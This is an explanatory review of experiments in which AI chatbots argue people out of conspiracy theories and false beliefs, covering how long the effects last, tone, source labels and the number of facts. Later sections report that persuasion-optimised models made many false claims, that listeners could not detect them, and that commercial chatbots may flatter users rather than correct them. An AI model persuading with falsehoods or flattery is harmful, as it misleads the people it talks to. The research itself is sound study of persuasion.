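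But having friends who agree with you is different from losing them if you change your mind, and participants in an anonymous survey don't face that loss because no one they know is watching. The researchers accept that they may have missed the most committed believers, but point out that people signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out. This makes it less likely that believers avoided the study because of its subject, but the sample still leaves out people who would never join a survey panel. Activists who run a group or have built a reputation on a theory would probably change less than the average participant, and these experiments do not show whether they would change at all.

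## How long does the change last, and which beliefs does it reach?

The needs account predicts that people who give up a conspiracy theory will drift back to it, and the reasoning account predicts that they won't. Costello and colleagues tested this by asking the participants in Study 1 of the 2024 experiments to rate their theory again about ten days after the conversation, and again after two months.

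At both follow-ups, the average belief rating was within a point of its level right after the conversation, and neither difference was statistically significant. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.2 to 2.3. A rebound of two points is therefore possible, but it would undo only a small part of the original 16.8-point effect.

About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their theory, so the researchers repeated the calculation assuming that all of them had returned to their old rating. The effect was still 12.7 points, with a confidence interval from 9.5 to 15.9. If the effect had held steady among everyone else, this assumption alone would have reduced it from 16.8 points to about 14.4. The effect may therefore have faded slightly among those who completed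 the follow-up, although a difference that small could be chance.

### What "durable" can mean after two months

Two months is a long follow-up for this field but short compared with how long people hold these theories, and it can't show what someone will believe after a year or two.

The result is also an average, so it would look the same if everyone had kept their new rating or if some people had returned to their theory while others moved further from it. It also reflects ordinary life, in which some participants would have met new arguments for their theory and many would not. A recently changed belief can change again, as when Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories and a later correction reversed the effect. The 2024 follow-up did not test whether a persuasive video or a group of like-minded friends could reverse a debunking as easily.

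The effects of fact-checks seem to fade much faster. During the 2020 US election season, researchers ran eight panel experiments, in which the same people answer questions several times, with 17,629 participants in all. They measured how much fact-checks of false political claims improved the accuracy of people's beliefs, then asked again a week later and, for some claims, more than two weeks later. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9 per cent of the effect was left after a week and 34.3 per cent after more than two weeks, correcting the 66 and 50 per cent given in the original article. The 34.3 per cent figure is not distinguishable from zero. Of the six claims that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one, that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, still showed a detectable effect.

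This comparison favours the AI dialogues, but the two kinds of study also dealt with different kinds of belief. The 2024 participants had each chosen a theory that mattered to them and explained why they believed it. People who read a fact-check may have given the claim little thought before and may soon forget both the claim and the correction. So it is hard to tell how much of the difference in durability comes from the conversation and how much from the kind of belief.

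### Theories the conversation did not mention

After the conversation, Study 1 participants rated the 15 theories on the opening list again, so the researchers could look for spillover, a change in beliefs that the conversation did not discuss. Average belief in theories other than each person's focal conspiracy fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group, from a starting average in the high thirties, and rose by 1.64 points in the control group (*d* = 0.21).

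That average includes many theories that participants had never believed, and a rating near zero has little room to fall. The researchers therefore did a separate analysis of the theories that each person had rated above 50 at the start. Belief in those fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and by 3.32 points in the control group, so the conversation accounts for about six of the nine points. After two months the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 8.4.

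Belief in other conspiracy theories may have fallen for several reasons. Many theories rest on the same assumptions, such as the idea that thousands of officials can keep a secret for decades, so an argument against one theory may weaken belief in others. Participants may also have picked up a habit of looking for ordinary explanations. Or they may have worked out what the researchers wanted and lowered all their ratings to match, although this effect should have worn off over two months.

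In Study 2, the treatment group reported stronger intentions than the control group to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (a standardised effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue with people who believe it (0.42). These effects are moderate, but stating an intention in a survey is easy, and the researchers did not check whether participants later followed through.

The conversation had no clear effect on willingness to join a protest in support of the theory. Intentions fell slightly (−0.12), but the confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.03, so the fall could be due to chance. Few participants had meant to protest, which left little room for a drop. The experiment therefore can't show whether a dialogue would dissuade someone who already planned to protest, and protesting is probably the behaviour that matters most to people who worry about conspiracy theories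 leading to violence.

### Conspiracy theories about events in the news

There is much less evidence to use in an argument when an event has only just happened. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about his motives. He had left no manifesto, and his online posts were sparse and contradictory. Within a week, half of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 38 per cent had heard that Democratic operatives planned it, according to a survey cited in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold*. About one in nine believed each story.

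Costello and colleagues ran their experiment 3 to 11 days after the shooting. They reported 789 participants in an early draft. In the 2026 version, they report 472 and add a second experiment with 1,042 people, which they ran 6 to 8 days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026).

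Participants in both experiments described their suspicions about the event and rated their confidence in them. The researchers then assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued against the theory, have a conversation about something unrelated, or read a list of the known facts.

| | Trump shooting, 2024 | Kirk assassination, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief compared with unrelated conversation | 7.0 points (*d* = 0.38) | 7.5 points (*d* = 0.37) |
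| Fall in belief compared with list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point (the first row minus the second). The conversations lowered it more, even though the AI had few additional facts to offer. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on evidence than it had for older theories, and more on urging people to wait for reliable information and asking what would change their minds.

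Republicans were more likely than Democrats to hold conspiracy theories about these events, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the two groups changed their minds. The conversations about Kirk also raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation, though not significantly more than the list of facts did. The conversations did not change support for political violence, which was already near the bottom of the scale.

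In September 2024, police caught another gunman hiding on Trump's property. Four days later, the researchers began a follow-up survey open to everyone from the first experiment. Participants who had talked with the debunking AI two months earlier were less likely to say that the truth about the second assassination attempt would stay hidden from all but a select few.

The 2026 version reports odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.48, so Costello and colleagues' early draft was a little too strong in describing these participants as "half as likely" to believe such theories. An odds ratio divides the odds of holding a belief in the treated group by the odds in the control group. If half of the control group held a belief, their odds would be one to one, and an odds ratio of 0.5 would make the treated group's odds one to two. A third of the treated group would then hold the belief, which is a fall of a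 third rather than a half.

A stricter test gave a weaker result. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker opened fire in a Michigan church and set it alight. The researchers ran a preregistered follow-up (they published their analysis plan beforehand) with 872 participants from the Kirk experiment. Those who had talked with the debunking AI were no less likely than the others to believe conspiracy theories about the church attack (a difference of 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, but that result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

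The researchers point out that fewer people initially believed conspiracy theories about the church attack, which would make an effect harder to find. There was also some evidence that people's experimental group and their belief after the conversation influenced whether they came back for the follow-up, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction. The experiment on Trump's shooting was not preregistered, so its encouraging follow-up result deserves less weight than the null result for the church attack. Debunking one theory may make people a little more sceptical of the next, but the evidence is mixed.

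### Antisemitic theories

Some theories are much older than these and closely tied to prejudice against a group of people. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six theories about Jews. The most popular was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. More than one in ten people in the initial sample endorsed even the least popular theory, that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable.

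Each participant explained their belief and the evidence for it. One group then discussed the belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. A third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterargument.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than in the control group (*d* = 0.64), close to the effect in the 2024 experiments, and by 9.3 points more than among people who only read the warning. Calling a belief dangerous therefore accounted for about four points, and the arguments for the rest. The comparison also makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because people who only read the warning also knew what the researchers thought.

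A group of 112 participants made claims in support of the Great Replacement, the theory that there is a plot to replace white Christians with other groups. Sixty per cent of these claims came from only one person each, so a single leaflet could have answered only a fraction of them. The conversation worked less well for the quarter of participants who believed the six theories most strongly, and for those who felt least favourable towards Jews.

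Rabb and colleagues also asked how favourably participants felt towards Jews. The conversation had no overall effect on these feelings, because most participants already felt fairly favourable. Among the 266 who did not, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group, even though the model was instructed only to debunk the theory.

About five weeks later, 896 participants rated their theory again. The researchers estimated that 49 per cent of the original effect remained by comparing people who had started with the same rating but changed by different amounts. If one person's rating had dropped by 20 points more than another's during the experiment, the gap between them at follow-up was about 10 points. By the same method, they estimated that 53 per cent of the improvement in attitudes towards Jews remained, but a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up found no significant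 difference in those attitudes, so that improvement may not have lasted.

### Claims of election fraud

For many voters, believing that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election has become part of being a Republican, so it is a hard case for the reasoning account. In the 2024 experiments, belief in theories about the election fell by 10.6 points. Later studies of Republicans have found smaller effects from a conversation and larger ones from a much longer programme.

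Shortly before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud (*Dialogues on Democracy*, 2026). They used Lucid, the supplier whose participants tend to pay less attention. GPT-4 Turbo argued against each person's own claim. In one version it also tailored its arguments to values the person had described earlier, but this made no significant difference.

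For comparison, some participants talked to a model that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use facts or reasoning. In the second experiment, another group debated cats and dogs. The *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* report that, in the main analysis, the evidence-based conversation lowered belief by roughly four to five points more than in the comparison group. In the preregistered sample, the effects were only two to three points.

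In the preregistered sample of the second experiment, the simple contradiction lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.3 points compared with the debate about pets, and the evidence lowered it by 2.8. But the contradiction did not change people's confidence in the specific claim they had written, which fell by 3.1 points after a conversation with evidence. Perhaps being told they were wrong made some people adjust their answer to the general question without giving up any of their reasons.

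The participants who believed most strongly in election fraud changed their minds the most, the reverse of the pattern for antisemitic theories. Hopkins and colleagues measured belief immediately before and after the conversation, so their results do not show whether these small changes lasted.

In the four days before the 2024 election, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues gave 871 conservative Republicans a long course of training rather than a short conversation (*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*). The training had about 24 modules on subjects such as who handles ballots and whether non-citizens vote, with quizzes and an AI tutor to answer questions. It also debunked false claims made by Democrats, such as that Trump's campaign worked with Russian officials to alter vote counts in 2016. A control group did similar training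 on the three branches of government. Participants earned $8.85 on average, partly for correct answers, but nothing for changing their minds.

Confidence in US elections, measured on a 100-point scale, rose 9.6 points more in the election group than in the control group (*d* = 0.64). Among those who distrusted elections at the start, it rose 14.7 points (*d* = 0.92). People also became more confident that the coming election would be fair, although the training did not mention it.

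Two weeks after a long course of accurate information, its effects on confidence in elections generally and in the 2020 election had shrunk to 30 to 38 per cent of their initial size. This probably understates how much people retained, because the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their old view. Trump had also won in the meantime, which may have narrowed the gap by making Republicans in the control group more confident in elections. The AI was only a tutor in this study, so the results are better evidence about learning facts than about debating with a chatbot.

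### Why some effects faded and others did not

The estimates of how much remains range from a third to nearly everything.

| What people received | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks of political claims | 1 week | 49 per cent |
| Fact-checks of political claims | more than 2 weeks | 34 per cent, not distinguishable from zero |
| Training on elections | 2 weeks | about a third |
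| AI conversation about an antisemitic theory | about 5 weeks | 49 per cent |
| AI conversation about the person's own theory (2024) | 2 months | no significant change |

Costello and colleagues took the result in the last row as a sign that participants had thought about the arguments and absorbed them. Psychologists call this the central route to persuasion and associate it with more lasting change than, for example, a speaker's charm produces. This may well be part of the explanation. But the participants who trained on election facts also studied arguments closely, with quizzes to check their understanding, and much of their change still disappeared.

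Part of the gap between the two AI conversation studies comes from how they calculated persistence. The 2024 study compared each group's belief at the end of the conversation with its belief later. In the antisemitism study, average belief among people who had the debunking conversation fell from 82.3 before it to 67.4 just after, then rose to 70.3 five weeks later. By the 2024 study's measure, they kept about 80 per cent of their fall, and the three-point rebound is close to what the 2024 data allow. The effect relative to the control group shrank to about half, mainly because the control group's belief also fell in the meantime.

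A good part of the change will probably last a month or two after someone talks with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believe. Only one experiment supports the claim that the change does not fade at all.

### Can people spot falsehoods without the AI?

Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was fake has corrected one mistake, but it would be more useful if they also got better at recognising new false claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens, with 67 people over a month.

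Participants looked at news headlines paired with images, some genuine and some made with AI, and said whether each was real or fake. They then discussed each one with GPT-4o, which could search the web and had a prompt adapted from the 2024 experiments. If a participant was wrong, the chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer over as many as nine rounds. Otherwise it supported their judgment. Participants then judged new items on their own. The researchers repeated this in three sessions.

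Accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average with the chatbot's help. But participants' unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after they talked with the chatbot, was 15.3 per cent lower in week 4 than at the beginning, mainly because they were worse at recognising fake items. Rani and colleagues concluded that people may come to depend on the AI and lose some of their own ability to judge.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and their scores on those items did not change significantly over the month. If people were losing a skill, these scores should have fallen too. Participants may instead have been tired or less careful after a long conversation in which the chatbot did most of the reasoning. The sample was also small, and each person judged only four new items at a time, so a few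 harder pictures could have changed the result. The safer conclusion is that a month of these conversations did not make people better at spotting false news on their own.

This is compatible with the spillover in the 2024 study. To doubt a conspiracy theory, a person mainly needs to ask whether so many people could have kept quiet and whether there is a simpler explanation, and a conversation about one theory gives some practice in both. Judging a news photograph depends on details such as the lighting, and being told the right answer about one picture helps little with the next. The chatbot was also more reliable in this experiment than it would be in ordinary use. Before the study, the researchers tested it on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants had little reason to learn when to doubt it.

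## What in the conversation changes people's minds?

The chatbot in the 2024 experiments gave people facts and evidence that addressed the reasons each person had typed for their belief. Its replies were also long and polite, and it may have seemed politically neutral. The researchers had instructed it to persuade. Any of these features might have lowered belief, but everyone in the treatment group got all of them together, so the comparison with the control group can't show which ones mattered.

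Costello and colleagues had a language model list the strategies it would use to persuade someone in this experiment, then rate how far the chatbot had used each one. By its ratings, the chatbot extensively used evidence for a different explanation in 83 per cent of conversations, and encouraged critical thinking at least moderately in 99 per cent. It did less to find common ground and express understanding, and used emotional appeals even less.

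This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers did not check the model's ratings against those of trained human raters. It also shows only what the chatbot did most often, which may not be what changed people's minds.

### Removing one feature at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, which had 1,297 participants, Costello and colleagues compared eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4, varying its main features. These are the changes that bear most directly on the possible causes:

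| What the researchers changed | What this tests | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|---|
| They told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds | Whether people were trying to please the researchers | Yes, by 9.1 points, against 10.9 with the usual instructions |
| They asked participants to debate the AI | Whether people must be in a cooperative mood | Yes |
| The AI gave factual information but did not otherwise try to persuade | The instruction to persuade | Yes |
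| The AI kept its explanations concise | Length | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence | Facts and evidence | No detectable fall |

The conversations stopped reducing conspiracy beliefs only when the AI gave no evidence. A version that presented evidence but skipped the chitchat and rapport-building still worked, according to MIT Sloan. The NZ Herald reported Rand as saying that factual correction "without the niceties" worked just as well as the usual conversation.

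The version without evidence may have had some effect despite its null result. If that group was as small as the one told of the AI's aim, the experiment could have missed a fall in belief of a few points. Contradiction alone may well have a small effect, as it did when Rabb and colleagues only warned believers in antisemitic theories that their belief was dangerous. Withholding evidence may also have done some harm, because people who list their reasons and get no answer to any of them may conclude that no answer exists.

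Costello and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the tactics the AI used. Only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so a receptive participant may have drawn more reasoning out of the AI. Participants' explanations may also be unreliable, because people like to think that reason persuaded them.

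The version in which the AI did not try to persuade is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots, which aren't normally instructed to talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory. It suggests that a chatbot can change a user's mind just by giving the relevant facts. But the AI in the experiment was instructed to give those facts, and an ordinary chatbot may not volunteer them. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial models mostly give fairly good information, but that they are also meant to produce answers people like. He thought it was unclear how much they would correct users rather than flatter them.

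He also described newer experiments on the AI's tone that the researchers had not yet written up. An affirming AI and a neutral one were equally effective, while a condescending one was somewhat less so. When participants thought they were talking to a human expert, condescension did not reduce the effect on belief, but it made them less interested in talking to the expert. Politeness may therefore matter more outside experiments, where people can walk away without losing a participation fee.

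### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

People might take a correction better from a machine than from a person. A chatbot belongs to no party or social class, and admitting a mistake to a program is less embarrassing than admitting it to a person. If that explained the results, a person presenting the same facts would be less persuasive.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's label and writing style affect how much people change their minds. They recruited 955 people through Lucid, of whom 506 described a conspiracy theory they believed. The other 449 named none, so the researchers asked them for a belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an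 AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12 per cent, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points, or about 6 per cent. Both fell under both labels, and neither the label nor the style significantly affected the size of the fall. Everyone in the experiment had a debunking conversation, so these figures only compare confidence before and after it, and a point or two of the fall may be ordinary drift.

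The gap between the two kinds of belief is harder to interpret. It may be, as Rand told The Wall Street Journal, that conspiracy theories are especially vulnerable to evidence because most are so implausible that the truth makes more sense once people hear it. But the groups may also have differed in other ways, since the people who named another kind of belief were those who had not named a conspiracy theory.

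Of the participants given the cover story that they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, and it favoured the model without label or style by about 518,000 to one. This ratio does not rule out a small effect, because the other model had six extra terms for label, style and their combinations, and a model with that many unnecessary terms can be strongly disfavoured even if one of them has a small real effect.

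Ballot and colleagues found that an AI changed people's minds more when it was presented as a human, the opposite of what they had predicted. In their experiment on COVID-19 theories, people who thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lowered their belief by 13.8 points more than the control group, compared with 7.9 points more for people who knew they were debating an AI. The same model wrote the replies under the same instructions in both cases. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

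A weakness of this experiment is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human-label group. If these people had been included and had changed their minds only as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI, the effect of the human label would have been about 12 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been about 9 points, barely more than with the AI label.

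Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI, especially on the subject of their health. The roles may also have mattered. An "expert" can sound like a spokesman for the official side, which conspiracy believers distrust, while a student or trainee probably does not. The earlier study found no effect of the source, but Boissin warned against generalising from this, telling Dolan in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) that the source might still matter in other settings. Neither experiment found that people are more easily persuaded by a machine, so the chatbot's effect does not depend on people knowing that they are talking to one.

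An AI seems to be more persuasive when it appears politically neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

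Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. Distrust therefore weakened the correction, but most of the effect remained even when people had a new reason to think the chatbot was against them. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more.

### Answering the person's own reasons

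The 2024 experiments were based on the idea that a correction works better when it answers the believer's own reasons. The studies of breaking news offer some support, since a conversation lowered belief much more than a list of facts did. But a conversation also takes more time and effort than reading a list, so tailoring the correction may not explain the whole difference.

Research on political opinions has found little benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message written by AI.

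A far larger project did find a benefit from conversation, but little from personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on a political issue. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the model information about the person increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. In one version, the model received the person's starting opinion and their own explanation of it, much like what the 2024 researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo.

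Answering people's reasons may still help, because these findings show only that knowing those reasons in advance added little. Models without personal information could still respond to the reasons people gave during the conversation. Tailoring may also matter more for conspiracy theories than for policies. Most political issues have a few familiar arguments on each side, whereas most of the claims that Rabb and colleagues collected in support of the Great Replacement came from only one person each. To measure the benefit of tailoring properly, researchers would need to compare it with a conversation just as long and full of facts in which the AI ignored what the person had written.

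### The number of facts

In the political conversations, the amount of information mattered much more than personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including reframing the issue in terms of the person's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

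The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested. The most persuasive versions made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than 6. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these versions beat the average.

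Experiments on elections in three countries had similar results. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbots persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. According to PsyPost, the chatbots' persuasive power fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Some of the effect remained, unlike in *Just the Facts*. This may be because people choose candidates partly for their values and character, which a chatbot can discuss without facts, whereas a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened and is hard to argue against without evidence.

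Chatbots that make more claims usually write more too, so the number of claims might matter only because it goes along with length or speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to separating these effects. They had AI models compete with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but still moved opinions 4.6 points less than the AI did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

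The researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length as theirs. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching in the meantime. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

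Slowing the AI changed both how much it wrote and how many claims it made, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of facts. But when the researchers included the number of words and the number of claims in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average persuasiveness. The percentage would be far lower for individual conversations, because people's responses vary much more than group averages do.

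Longer replies therefore seem to help mainly because they have room for more facts. Even with replies of about 55 words, the slowed AI moved opinions by roughly 10 points, about 70 per cent of its full effect. This fits the result for the concise AI in *Just the Facts*, since a short reply can still contain the key fact.

It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If it is the last, evidence changes minds, but not because people reason about it carefully.

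The effects also differ in how long they last. Five to ten months after the political conversations, only 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained. The 2024 study of conspiracy theories followed people for only two months, so the results are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason for caution in applying findings about political opinions to conspiracy beliefs.

### More facts, but not always true ones

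Across the 2025 project's conversations, an AI fact-checker that the researchers had tested against professionals rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive versions overall got about 30 per cent of their claims wrong, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

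The extra persuasion did not seem to come from falsehood itself. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. It is more likely that a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs short of true ones.

In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could not tell how much was false. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on that study, noted that this happened even though the chatbots had explicit instructions to be truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025).

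In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the fact-checker rated almost every claim true. An AI arguing against a false theory has plenty of true evidence to use, whereas the political models had to defend whatever position the researchers assigned. False claims can also persuade people, so the finding that facts persuade is reassuring only when the AI's claims are true.

### Correcting a belief and explaining it

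All these experiments test what lowers a belief, not why someone adopted it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their results did not wholly rule out a role for needs and motivations.

Facts might work partly by meeting a need. The participant in the Miami conversation wanted to know why so many police had come to a shopping mall. The alien theory offered an explanation, and the chatbot offered a more believable one, so the participant could give up the theory without being left puzzled. Researchers could test this by measuring how certain and in control people feel before and after a debunking conversation. If a theory met a need that the facts don't, people who give it up should feel less certain or less in control afterward.

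Differences between people do not settle the question either. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was larger for people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. The reasoning account would predict this, but such people may also have had less need of their theory already. When DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants thought that the chatbot favoured the other party, they argued back more, which suggests that identity affects how people respond to evidence even when it still persuades them.

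An AI may not have to supply the evidence itself. Conspiracy believers also became less sure after talking to a chatbot that prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, according to *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*.

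## Does gentle questioning work as well as factual challenge?

Advice that a chatbot be gentle with conspiracy believers could mean several things. The chatbot could give the facts in a kind tone. It could ask questions that lead people to examine their own reasons, without giving them any information. Or it could respond to their feelings without addressing whether the belief is true (gentle non-engagement). The evidence for each approach is quite different.

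### A kind tone

A model can be kind while correcting factual errors. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) proposes a system prompt that tells a model to acknowledge people's feelings briefly and to correct wrong beliefs "clearly, not agreeably". The question here is whether the warmth makes the correction more effective.

The best test so far is an experiment in which Costello and colleagues compared eight versions of the debunking conversation. They had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, then combined the ratings into broader scores, including one for rapport (such as validating the person and finding shared values) and one for evidence (such as rebutting the person's claims and offering other explanations). The table compares four versions, giving the differences in standard deviations (SD).

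| Version of the conversation | Rapport, compared with usual | Evidence, compared with usual | Fall in belief (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual debunking | – | – | 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Informing without trying to persuade | 1.42 SD lower | about the same | 11.6 points (7.9 to 15.3) |
| As short as possible | 1.12 SD lower | 0.35 SD lower | 13.8 points (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Persuading without evidence | about the same | 1.90 SD lower | 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3) |

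Belief fell at least as far in the two versions with much less rapport as in the usual version. In the version with the usual rapport but no evidence, it fell only about a third as far. An early summary by Costello and colleagues reported no effect in that version, but the full analysis found a small one. That drop is close to the one of about four points that a warning alone produced in belief in antisemitic theories, so people may have been responding mainly to being told that they were wrong.

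The conversations without evidence were often tender. The AI acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and turned to stories, comparisons and the people the events had hurt. It asked one participant, who thought the US government had destroyed the Twin Towers, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. That person's belief rating stayed at 60. Another participant's rating for a theory about UFOs fell from 85 to 10 after the AI compared UFO stories to childhood tales of hidden treasure, but such a large drop was far from typical.

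Belief did not fall further in conversations that scored higher on rapport. Each extra standard deviation of rapport was associated with a 0.1-point smaller drop in belief (with a confidence interval from 2.2 points smaller to 1.9 points larger), while each extra standard deviation of evidence was associated with a 4.9-point larger drop. These are only correlations, and they depend on one AI model's ratings of another's messages.

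Tone may still matter, because the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit from warmth. Some participants whose belief had not fallen complained that the AI was cold, and one said it was like "reading words from a textbook". In Rand's newer experiments, condescension did some harm but affirmation worked no better than neutrality, which suggests that an AI should avoid being rude but gains little from extra warmth.

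Sounding too sure may also be a mistake. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment on the detail and confidence of an AI's messages. People were more likely to reverse their opinion when the message had more facts, citations and statistics, but overconfident wording made them less likely to do so.

### Questions instead of answers

In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how confident they are in a belief, why they hold it, and what would change their minds. The philosopher Peter Boghossian described the method in *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, so religious belief was an early target. The questioner is supposed to get people to notice for themselves that their reasons are weaker than they had thought, without debating them or supplying facts.

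Gentle questioning might work, because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, such as how everyday objects work, and become less confident once they try. In a 2013 experiment, asking people to explain how a policy they favoured would achieve its goal reduced their support for it. But Crawford and Ruscio later failed to replicate that result in three attempts. The evidence for street epistemology was only anecdotal, because long one-to-one conversations are too expensive to run with large samples.

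A chatbot makes them cheap. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a test that ran in April 2024 with 2,036 Americans, whom the researchers chose to resemble the adult population. Participants in the conspiracy part of the study rated seven theories from 0 to 10. If someone rated at least one theory 6 or higher, the researchers picked the one closest to 8 and assigned the person to do one of three things:

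- chat for about five minutes with "Chip", a chatbot running on GPT-4
- list their reservations about the theory
- list their reasons for believing it

A quarter of the participants instead considered ordinary statements about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and listed their reservations about one they agreed with.

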